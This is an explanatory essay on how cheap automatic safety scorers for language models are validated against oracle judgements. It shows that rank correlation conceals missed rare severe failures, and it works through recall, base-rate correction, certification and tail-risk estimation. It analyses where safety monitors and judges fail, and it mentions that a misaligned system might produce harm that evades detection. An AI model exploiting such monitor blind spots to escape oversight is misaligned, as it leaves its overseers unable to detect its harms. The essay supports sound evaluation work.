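# Rare severe failures and why rank correlation overstates how well cheap safety scorers match an oracle

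## Cheap scorers, oracles and how one is checked against the other

To evaluate a language model's safety, evaluators send it thousands of prompts, or let it work as an agent with access to files and a browser, and record what it writes and does. Someone then has to decide how harmful each record is. Careful judgement is slow and expensive, so evaluators tend to score almost all of the records with a cheap automatic method, which they compare with careful judgement on a sample. If the two sets of scores correlate well, they adopt the cheap method.

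The careful judgement is the *oracle* and the cheap method is the *scorer*. An oracle is whatever judgement the evaluator has decided to treat as the reference, and despite its name it can be wrong.

### Why evaluators want a substitute

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) ran fifteen reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) on about 41,000 prompts each and judged both the reasoning and the final answer, roughly 1.2 million texts in all. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) prices three crowd workers at about $0.60 per item, against $0.017 for a judge built on GPT-6 Astra. At the human rate, 1.2 million texts would cost more than $700,000, and that rate assumes each person reads for one minute, which is optimistic for a long reasoning trace. Specialists cost far more, up to $500 an hour for an oncologist according to *Metric Match*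 (2026).

Evaluators who replace people with a frontier model, one of the most capable on sale, still look for savings. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that a thousand judgements of database queries cost $30 with Anthropic's Opus, $0.40 with the small model gpt-4o-mini and $0.10 with an open model on the evaluator's own hardware. Records of agents cost more to judge because the judge may have to inspect the environment where the agent acted. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, paid about $0.51 per record for such an inspection with GPT-4.1 and under $0.04 with a DeepSeek model.

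An evaluator who wants to check every action of a running agent also needs a fast scorer, because each answer must arrive before the next action. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives this as the reason agent pipelines use small judges.

### What serves as an oracle, and what as a scorer

One common oracle is a reward model, a network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses to score how good a response is. A cost model is trained the same way to score how harmful a response is. *IR³* (2026) treats a reward model as ground truth and measures how well a reconstructed version matches it. Besides Spearman's rank correlation, it reports how much the two models' top-scoring 10% of responses overlap, because a correlation over all responses can miss disagreements about the highest-scoring ones.

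A frontier-model judge, which grades the record against a rubric, is more flexible. If the record comes from an agent, a program can sometimes grade it instead. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) applies fixed rules to permissions, tool receipts and changes to the system's state, and uses no language model to decide whether the agent broke a policy. Such programs can be very accurate. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the application's state matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a language-model judge matched them on 95. Those verdicts were about whether the agent had finished the task, however, not whether it had done harm. A rule also catches only what its author thought of, so a check that covers one destination folder misses a stolen file that the agent writes somewhere else.

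The evidence an oracle sees can matter as much as its ability. In two of the environments that Setia and colleagues used, two judges both gave verdicts on 66 confirmed harms. The judge that read only the agent's transcript found 35. Adding the second judge, which inspected the files and accounts afterwards, brought the total to 62. An evaluator who used the transcript judge as the oracle would have missed nearly half of these harms.

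Human experts are the last kind of oracle, and the scarcest. Their ratings remain the standard in safety and mental-health assessment, according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026). In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three frontier models each grade 3,000 chatbot messages for psychological safety, while one psychologist graded 201. They describe the psychologist's ratings as a reference with documented biases.

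The most familiar cheap scorer is a small judge model, which works like a frontier judge at a fraction of the price. A trained classifier returns only probabilities over a fixed list of answers, without a written explanation. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested one such classifier, Jev, on 5,003 verdicts, some of them about chatbot replies to health questions. The run cost $0.063, about a thousandth of a cent per verdict. Three language-model judges from their vendors' cheaper tiers cost 29 to 325 times as much, and Jev was significantly less accurate than these judges in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

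On the verdicts that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, the language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. So when an evaluator validates a cheap scorer against a frontier judge, part of the agreement may be shared mistakes, which only a different kind of oracle would reveal.

A probe needs even less compute. It is a very small classifier that works on the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) took the activations at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B and combined them across the words of the conversation, using learned weights, to produce a score between 0 and 1. Because the model computes these activations anyway, the probe uses about a millionth of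 the compute that a separate language-model monitor does.

The cheapest scorer is a keyword rule, which flags a text if it contains certain words or lacks a phrase of refusal. Keyword rules can look better than they are if particular words in the examples give away the label. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write training examples directly, they had to filter out texts in which words like "minor" or "trivial" largely gave away the label.

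Whether one of these methods is the oracle or the scorer depends on the study. GPT-4o was the oracle for the probes, but *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, used it as the scorer and eighteen bilingual annotators as the oracle.

### Severity, alarms and the confusion table

*Severity* is how harmful the oracle rates a case on an ordered scale. *Chain of Risk*, for instance, grades from 1 (no meaningful concern) to 5 (a severe violation). The *severity cut* is the lowest oracle grade that counts as a severe failure, which is 4 in that paper. Moving it changes which cases the scorer should flag. The *alarm threshold* is the scorer's value at or above which a case is flagged, so moving it changes how many cases the scorer flags.

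Suppose an oracle and a scorer both go through 10,000 responses, with the severity cut at 4.

| | Oracle: severe (4–5) | Oracle: not severe (1–3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer flags | 30 | 199 | 229 |
| Scorer does not flag | 20 | 9,751 | 9,771 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are severe failures (50 of 10,000, or 0.5%). *Recall at a fixed severity* is the share of severe cases that the scorer flags (30 of 50, or 60%). *Precision* is the share of flagged cases, shown in the top row, that are severe (30 of 229, or 13%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-severe cases that the scorer flags (199 of 9,950, or 2%). Lowering the alarm threshold never lowers recall or the false-positive rate.

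*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) defines the *critical-miss rate* as the share of severe cases that the scorer rates as minor or harmless. A severe case rated "medium" isn't counted, so the rate can be lower than one minus recall. If every unflagged case counts as a miss, the two are equal, and the table gives 40%.

Overall accuracy is close to useless here, because a scorer that never flagged anything would agree with the oracle about severity in 99.5% of cases, more often than the scorer in the table, which agrees in 97.8%.

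Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, so precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision in deployment. At a false-positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. ("High-stakes" means that a conversation could lead to serious consequences, which is broader than harm.) Half the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, so about 98% of the probe's flags would be right. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 4%.

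### Three uses, three kinds of agreement

Evaluators use scorers for at least three jobs, and a scorer that suits one may not suit the others.

*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) replaced GPT-4.1 as judge with the cheaper open model Qwen3-32B and checked the replacement with Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, which compare orderings. This was a sensible choice because the paper explicitly uses the scores to rank models, not for their absolute values. GPT-4.1 gave slightly lower scores throughout, but a shift that affects every model equally does not change the ranking. Mistakes on single responses may also average out in each model's mean score. A judge's bias towards particular models does not average out. In the psychological-safety study by Keeman and Keeman, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave responses from its own family a mean of 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, while the two other judges gave the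 same responses 3.16. Even for ranking, then, the scorer's errors must be about the same for every model in the comparison.

A scorer used to choose which transcripts to read first must rank the severe cases near the top of the pile, but it hardly matters whether its scores mean anything in themselves. A false alarm takes only a few minutes of a reader's time. McKenzie and colleagues recommend their probes for something like this role, as a first filter in front of an expensive monitor. However, their filter passes on the cases with probe scores closest to the median, because it treats those as the ones where the probe is least certain. In a balanced test set, the median falls roughly at the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes cases. If severe cases made up 0.5% of the pile, the median case would be an ordinary harmless one, and the filter would send the wrong cases to the expensive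 monitor.

An evaluator may also want to certify that severe failures are rare. This is a claim about cases that nobody will read, and it depends on recall, which is determined by how many severe cases lie in the bottom row of the table. Ranking the other 9,950 cases well does nothing to support the claim. *When No Benchmark Exists* calls rank correlation the wrong metric for governance for this reason.

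In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), several cheap judges agreed with humans on whether a proof passes about as well as frontier judges did, within a margin of five percentage points and at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. Their rank correlation with the human score was lower, at 0.62 to 0.68, compared with 0.70 and 0.72 for the two frontier judges. Correlation alone would therefore have understated how well the cheap judges decide whether a proof passes. With safety scorers, the concern is that correlation overstates agreement with the oracle, but there too the measure should fit what the scorer is used for.

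### How evaluators validate scorers now

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used a language model to judge clinical text. In the 13 studies whose correlations between judge and expert it compared, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Ten of these were Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and three were Spearman rank correlations, so the median is not a typical *rank* correlation. The correlations varied widely even among safety tasks. One judge reached 0.94 on a single dimension of a psychosocial safety rubric, while another reached 0.48 on counselling responses across five safety dimensions.

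The review also compared raw agreement (13 studies, median 0.83) and Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance (10 studies, median 0.78). One study had raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of only 0.59, which can happen when a single category dominates the ratings. Li and colleagues rightly warn that correlation and agreement measure different things. Some of the reviewed studies reported recall or false negatives, but the review's synthesis covers only the three measures above, and none of them gives the share of dangerous answers that a judge rated as safe.

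Outside medicine, papers vary widely in how they check their scorers. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) justifies GPT-4o as its safety judge by citing earlier work in which such judges agreed with people about 80% of the time. *IndicSafe* did much more checking. Its annotators labelled 3,000 responses across harm categories, languages and models, and the average kappa with GPT-4o was 0.64.

*Chain of Risk* lies somewhere in between, and its validation is careful by the standards of the field. Li and colleagues used two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, and had three people grade 80 samples under the same twenty safety principles, giving 1,600 scores per grader. The Pearson correlation between judges and humans was 0.80 for reasoning and 0.82 for final answers, compared with 0.74 and 0.78 between humans. For the severe-or-not label, with the cut at 4, kappa between judges and humans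 was 0.71 and 0.74, also higher than between humans. The paper concludes that the judges are a reliable proxy for human safety judgements.

That seems fair for typical scores on samples like these. But 1,600 scores from 80 texts amount to far fewer than 1,600 independent tests, since some scores are obvious. Every scorer will give a text about poison a 1 on intellectual property, for example. More importantly, the sample was balanced across the paper's types of failure, and the real data are far from balanced. "Leak" cases, in which the reasoning is severe and the final answer is not, make up between 0.02% and 3.05% of prompts depending on the model, with a median of 0.24%.

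The balancing presumably relied on the judges' own verdicts, as no others existed for the full data. An even split over the four possible outcomes (severe in both stages, in the reasoning only, in the answer only, in neither) would then leave about twenty samples that the judges had passed as safe, and only those twenty could include severe cases that the judges missed altogether. If one in 500 of the passed cases were severe, there would be about 80 severe failures per model over 41,000 prompts. Twenty random draws would still contain none of them 96% of the time, and the correlation would look just as good.

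## Why a safety certificate rests on recall among severe failures

An evaluator who certifies a model as safe usually claims that its severe failures are rarer than some limit, such as 100 in a million responses. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, define certification in this way, as verifying that failure rates are below a safety threshold. The argument that such a certificate depends on the scorer's recall is short:

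1. The certificate puts an upper limit on the rate, or the number, of severe failures in deployment.
2. The evaluator estimates that rate from the cases that the scorer flags.
3. Severe cases that the scorer does not flag are therefore missing from the estimate.
4. So the estimate is too low by an amount that depends on recall, and the evaluator can correct it only by knowing the recall.

Relying on the scorer's flags is the step most open to challenge. An evaluator could instead have the oracle judge a random sample and estimate the rate of severe failures from that, so the scorer's misses could not bias the result. Feng and colleagues use this direct test as their baseline. But if one response in 10,000 is a severe failure, a random sample of 1,000 contains none 90% of the time. Some estimators combine a small random sample of oracle labels with the scorer's verdicts on everything else.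 The scorer's misses do not bias these either, but correcting for them depends on the severe cases in the sample, and usually there would be none. So when severe failures are rare, evaluators have little choice but to rely on the flags.

### From the flagged rate to the base rate

Write π for the base rate, R for recall, F for the false-positive rate and q for the flagged rate, the share of all cases that the scorer flags. Every flagged case is either a severe case that the scorer caught or a non-severe case that it flagged by mistake, so

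q = Rπ + F(1 − π).

For the earlier table of 10,000 responses, this gives 60% × 0.5% + 2% × 99.5% = 2.29%, which matches the 229 flags. In practice the evaluator sees q and wants π. Rearranging gives

π = (q − F) / (R − F).

The formula requires R to be larger than F, which is true of any scorer that does better than guessing. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and both *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) apply it to language-model judges. Many evaluators skip the correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the raw share of responses a judge marks as correct is generally a biased estimate of the true share. The same applies to the share it marks as harmful.

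The evaluator gets q by counting flags, and can estimate F from oracle labels on non-severe cases, which are plentiful. Estimating R requires severe cases, which are scarce, and these must resemble the severe cases seen in deployment. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of items from scientific reviews and used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. This assumes the same error rates throughout, as the paper notes. A safety evaluator who measured recall on blatant failures and applied it to subtler ones would overestimate recall, and so underestimate how often the model fails.

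The formula also breaks down when the flagged rate is no higher than the false-positive rate, because the estimate is then zero or negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets the estimate to zero in these cases, which for its judge means any flagged rate below 3.2%. An evaluator who followed this rule in a safety report could report a failure rate of zero for a model with many severe failures.

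*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an extreme case in which the automatic gate on a food-ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations, while human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. With q at zero, no value of recall makes the corrected rate positive. On a set of 220 conversations, the judge's notes described suspected bugs in 125, but the gate reacted only when the agent did not respond or failed a hard-coded check. The formula should therefore use the recall of the whole pipeline, up to the flag that the evaluator counts.

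### 100 severe failures in a million responses

Suppose a model gives a million responses, 100 of which are severe failures, and the scorer's recall is 56%. (The smallest judge in *When No Benchmark Exists* rated 44% of severe cases as low or harmless, so its recall would be 56% if every rating of medium or worse counted as a flag.) Suppose also that the oracle checks every flag and throws out the false alarms. On average, 56 confirmed failures remain. F is now zero and the formula becomes π = q/R, so the evaluator's conclusion depends on what recall they assume:

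| Assumed recall | Severe failures per million implied by 56 confirmed ones |
|---|---|
| 100% | 56 |
| 90% | 62 |
| 56% | 100 |
| 20% | 280 |
| 5% | 1,120 |

Checking the flags more carefully would not narrow this range, because the missing cases are not among them.

Feng and colleagues' test shows how imperfect recall affects certification. They convert a limit α on the true failure rate into a limit of F + (R − F)α on the flagged rate, then lower it to allow for sampling error, including error in the estimates of R and F. Suppose the limit is 100 severe failures per million, and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of certifying a model exactly at that limit. An evaluator who assumed perfect recall would certify a model with up to 83 confirmed failures in a million responses. If the evaluator had instead estimated recall at 56% from 50 severe cases, the cut-off would be 39. An evaluator who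 used the cut-off of 83 when recall was actually 56% would certify a model with 120 severe failures per million about 97% of the time.

The picture changes if nobody checks the flags. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the scorer flags 9,999 of the 999,900 non-severe responses along with the 56 severe ones. The flagged rate is then 1.0055%, about a hundred times the true failure rate. In principle the formula removes the false alarms:

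(1.0055% − 1%) / (56% − 1%) = 0.01%, or 100 per million.

A small error in F, the false-positive rate, makes the estimate useless. If the evaluator takes F to be 0.99%, the formula gives 282 severe failures per million, but at 1.01% it gives −82. To reduce the standard error of F to 0.01 percentage points, the oracle would have to label about a million non-severe responses, as many as the evaluator started with. Even if the evaluator knew F exactly, the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 100 between batches of a million, which is more than the 56 flags on actual severe failures.

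*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used the classifier Jev to count cases of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports. It warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless in this way at a base rate near one in a thousand, unless the false-positive rate is close to zero. The paper therefore applied the correction only to reports that an earlier stage had selected, about 78% of which were true cases. This solves the problem of false alarms, but the count still omits cases that the earlier stage missed.

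A safety evaluator can remove false alarms from the estimate by having the oracle check every flagged response, which here means 10,055 responses instead of a million. At the $0.51 per record that Setia and colleagues paid for their more expensive judge, that would cost about $5,100 rather than $510,000. After this check, recall is the main remaining unknown.

### Failures too rare to show up in a test

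A failure rate that looks negligible in a test can still mean many failures in deployment. At one severe failure per million queries, a million queries produce one failure on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, because some batches of a million contain several failures and others none. A billion queries would produce about a thousand failures, but a test with 1,000 prompts would have only a 0.1% chance of including at least one.

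In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures that did not occur in testing. They use each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a randomly sampled response to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, and a test with one response per query would almost certainly record a refusal. Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high those probabilities get as the number of queries grows.

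They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory (the statistics of very large or very small values) allows a simple approximation for the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of n queries, the highest score should be close to the one that only 1/n of queries exceed. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

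Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A tenfold error would be large for a certificate, but such a forecast is still more informative than a test in which nothing went wrong. The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt.

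The forecasts also depend on how the evaluator recognises harm. In most of the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, or of a keyword in it, and they point out that the same instructions in other words would not count. A detector that misses a constant share of harmful responses lowers every elicitation probability by the same factor. If it misses one kind of harm entirely, the queries that elicit that harm appear to have a probability of zero, so they cannot be among the ten highest scores and the forecast ignores them.

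In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give harmful responses when the same query is repeated. They used 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4. The risk also depends heavily on how a request is worded. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance of responding harmfully to a paraphrase of it.

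Since 10,000 samples per request is expensive, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful responses more likely. They then sample k responses from this version and correct for the change:

estimated probability of harm = (1/k) Σ [P_original(x) / P_unsafe(x)] · h(x).

Here x is a sampled response, the two P's are its probabilities under the original and unsafe versions, and h(x) is 1 if a judge classes it as harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that is a thousand times as likely under the unsafe version has a weight of one thousandth. Blending the two versions, or switching back to the original after the first part of the response, can keep these weights from varying too much. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and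 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

These harm rates are based on a judge that scores each response from 0 to 1, and Angell and colleagues count a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. If the judge wrongly passes a harmful response, h(x) is 0 and the response adds nothing to the estimate. Drawing more samples doesn't correct this error. The researchers acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might produce harm that evades detection.

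False alarms raise the figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses would flag at least one response to 63% of requests after 10,000 samples each, even if the model never did anything harmful. False alarms probably do not explain most of the 74%, because the same judge flagged responses to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If its false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's responses. But Llama's harmless responses may be harder to judge.

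### When recall matters less

One objection is that this argument gives too little weight to false alarms, which matter more than misses for some uses. If a scorer blocks responses in deployment, for example, every false alarm denies someone a legitimate answer. False alarms also dominate any estimate based on unchecked flags.

An evaluator could still use the unchecked flagged rate as a cautious upper limit if false alarms outnumber misses. In the example above, that would support a claim that the severe failure rate is below about 1%, which is a hundred times the true rate. The evaluator would also need some idea of the number of misses to know that false alarms outnumber them.

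When the oracle checks the flags, it can remove false alarms but cannot find the failures that the scorer missed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting Youden's J, which equals R − F, as a sign of whether corrected estimates will be stable. J gives both errors the same weight. A scorer with 56% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a J of 0.55, and so does one with 95% recall and a 40% false-positive rate. In the million responses above, the scorer with higher recall would find 95 of the 100 severe failures, but the oracle would have to check about 400,000 flags.

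Human review can catch failures that a scorer misses if people read cases whether or not the scorer flagged them. The reviewers in *Catching One in Five* did so, but they had only 100 conversations to read. In the example, 44 severe failures are among 989,945 unflagged responses, or about one in 22,500. A reviewer who read a thousand of these at random would have about a 4% chance of finding any. User reports could help because they don't depend on the scorer. If they revealed half of the 44, overall recall would rise to 78%.

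Reviewers also miss defects. When Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect.

A more promising objection is that misses cancel out when an evaluator only wants to compare two models. If the scorer has the same recall and false-positive rate on models A and B, subtracting one identity from the other gives

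q_A − q_B = (R − F)(π_A − π_B).

The measured difference between the two failure rates is smaller than the true difference, but it has the correct sign. When flags are confirmed, the ratio of the two rates is also correct.

Now suppose the scorer's error rate differs between the two models. Model A has 100 severe failures and the scorer catches 56% of them, while model B has 80 more obvious ones and the scorer catches 90%. The evaluator sees 56 failures from A and 72 from B, and so picks A, although B has fewer severe failures.

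Fiedler found a reversal like this with real judges, although they were judging correctness rather than harm. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Applying one shared correction to both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

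Fiedler therefore advises evaluators to measure J separately for each model before they share a correction between models. Sharing one requires a difference in J that is statistically compatible with zero, but meeting this condition does not guarantee a correct comparison, especially when the models are nearly tied. On mathematics questions, the difference in J met the condition and the true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, yet the raw verdicts still put Gemma 4.6 points behind.

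*When No Benchmark Exists* similarly relies on canceling out a judge's consistent tendency to score too high or too low. Its rules allow claims about which of two models is safer on a fixed set of scenarios but exclude "deployment certification". That restriction is sensible even if recall is identical for both models, because an evaluator who learns that one model fails half as often as another still doesn't know whether it fails 50 times in a million responses or 5,000.

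## What Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients count

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau both measure how similarly a scorer and an oracle order the same cases. Only the order matters, so doubling all of the scorer's values changes neither coefficient.

To compute rho, an evaluator ranks n cases from the least severe (1) to the most severe (n), first by the oracle's judgement and then by the scorer's. If d is the difference between a case's two ranks,

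rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Tau uses pairs of cases. A pair is *concordant* if the oracle and the scorer agree on which of the two cases is worse, and *discordant* if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where the denominator is the total number of pairs. Both coefficients are 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. These formulas assume that no two cases are tied.

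Suppose a scorer orders five responses correctly, except that it ranks the most dangerous one as the safest:

| Response | Oracle's rank | Scorer's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Crude joke | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Personal insult | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Phishing email | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Nerve-agent instructions | 5 | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 20, so rho = 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0. Of the ten pairs, the four that include the nerve-agent instructions are discordant and the other six are concordant, so tau = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

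If the scorer had only swapped two neighbouring responses, rho would be 0.9 and tau 0.8, whichever two it swapped. Ranking the recipe above the joke lowers both coefficients as much as ranking the phishing email above the nerve-agent instructions.

With only five responses, both coefficients drop sharply when the scorer misses the dangerous one. But if the scorer missed that same response among a thousand and ordered the other 999 perfectly, rho would be 0.994 and tau 0.996.

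### How rarity hides a miss

Suppose k of the n cases are severe, and the scorer ranks all of them as the safest. Everything else is perfect, including the order of the severe cases among themselves. Each severe case then drops n − k places and each of the others rises k places, so

Σd² = k(n − k)² + (n − k)k² = nk(n − k).

The discordant pairs are those that combine a severe case with a non-severe one, and there are k(n − k) of them. Putting these numbers into the two formulas gives

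rho = 1 − 6k(n − k)/(n² − 1) and tau = 1 − 4k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)).

In a large sample with base rate p = k/n, these become

rho = 1 − 6p(1 − p) and tau = 1 − 4p(1 − p).

| Base rate p | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 1% | 0.941 | 0.960 |
| 5% | 0.715 | 0.810 |
| 50% | −0.500 | 0.000 |

The scorer makes the same mistake in every row, and only the base rate changes. At a base rate of 0.1%, 0.2% of all pairs include a severe case. If the scorer got all of these pairs wrong, tau would fall by only about 0.004, because the other 99.8% of pairs contain only ordinary cases.

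Ranking the severe cases as the safest lowers rho slightly more than it lowers tau. *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho* (Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig, 2015) shows that both coefficients depend on the pairs in the wrong order. Tau counts each such pair once, while rho weights it by how far apart the two cases are in the ranking. The paper also works out which combinations of rho and tau are possible. When tau is positive, rho cannot be lower than (3 × tau − 1)/2, and a scorer that ranks the severe cases as the safest is exactly at this limit. No other mistake with the same tau would lower rho further, yet at a base rate of 0.1% this one lowers it by only 0.006.

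A scorer can also miss severe cases by ranking them in the middle of all cases. At the same base rate, rho is then about 0.9985 and tau 0.998, but any alarm threshold that flags fewer than half of the cases would miss every severe one.

There is another way to see how little the severe cases count. For any severity cut, the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen case above the cut gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case below it. An AUC of 1 means that the scorer separates the two groups perfectly. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, show that rho is a rescaled average of the AUCs at every possible cut. Without ties, and in large samples,

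(rho + 1)/2 = ∫ 6α(1 − α) AUC(α) dα,

where α is the share of cases below the cut and runs from 0 to 1. The weight 6α(1 − α) is largest when the cut is at the median and falls to zero at both ends. Cuts between the 25th and the 75th percentile have 69% of the total weight. Cuts within the most severe 1% of cases have 0.03%.

When the scorer ranks the most severe 0.1% as the safest, the AUC at the cut that separates them from the rest is 0, the worst possible value. The AUC at the median cut is still 0.998, and cuts near the median contribute most to rho.

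Gneiting and Walz see an advantage in giving more weight to pairs that are far apart in rank, since getting such pairs right tends to matter more in practice. That seems reasonable for their two examples, survival times and weather forecasts, but less convincing for harm, because thousands of ranks can separate two harmless responses while only ten may separate a rude response from a catastrophic one. However, their method lets an evaluator look at the AUC for one cut of special interest, and a safety evaluator has such a cut.

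### Choosing between two scorers

Even an evaluator who accepts that a high correlation proves little can go wrong by using correlation to choose the better of two scorers. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, ten of them catastrophes. Scorer A ranks those ten as the safest cases and orders the other 9,990 perfectly. Scorer B orders the safer half of the cases at random and the more severe half perfectly.

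The half that B orders randomly contains a quarter of all pairs, and on average half of those are discordant. This gives a tau of 1 − 2 × 1/8 = 0.75. For rho, the expected loss is the cube of the randomly ordered share, or 0.5³ = 0.125.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rho, all 10,000 cases | 0.994 | about 0.875 |
| Tau, all 10,000 cases | 0.996 | about 0.75 |
| Rho, the 100 most severe cases | 0.46 | 1.00 |
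| Catastrophes among the 100 highest scores | 0 | 10 |

A scores much higher than B on both coefficients, so an evaluator who selected by either one would pick A. But if the oracle then read the 100 cases that each scorer scored highest, it would find all ten catastrophes among B's cases and none among A's. B's weakness is that it can't tell which of two fairly safe responses is safer, and a safety certificate doesn't depend on that.

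Scorer A is unrealistic because it errs only on the worst cases. The example shows only that a rho of 0.994 is compatible with zero recall at this base rate. How likely that combination is depends on how real scorers' errors are distributed. A real scorer could still have a milder form of this flaw. For example, a keyword rule might handle insults and threats well but miss a polite, technical answer about pathogens.

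If the oracle gives numerical severities, comparing rho with Pearson's correlation, which uses the values rather than their ranks, may reveal a scorer like A. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to estimating properties of words such as familiarity, recommends computing both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients. Pearson's gives more weight to extreme values, so if Spearman's is higher, the two sets of scores agree mainly in the middle of the scale and diverge at the extremes.

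Comparing Pearson's correlation with Spearman's rho can expose scorer A's failure, but only if the oracle's scale extends far enough above the ordinary cases. Suppose the ordinary cases have severities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and A reproduces them exactly but gives each catastrophe a 0. If the oracle gives each catastrophe a 10, Pearson's correlation is 0.65, far below the rho of 0.994. If the oracle's scale stops at 1, Pearson's correlation is also 0.994, and the gap disappears. Grading scales in safety work usually have a maximum, often 5, so an evaluator should not be reassured when the two coefficients are similar.

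### Ties and yes/no oracles

Many oracles produce ties, because they sort thousands of responses into a few grades or only decide whether each one is harmful. To compute rho, analysts usually give tied cases the average of the ranks they occupy, so five cases tied for third to seventh place all get rank 5. Rho is then Pearson's correlation between the two sets of ranks. The formula with Σd² is a shortcut that is exact only without ties. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges' bias towards their own outputs, uses this tie-corrected rho to compare language-model judges with human annotators, because the ratings are ordinal.

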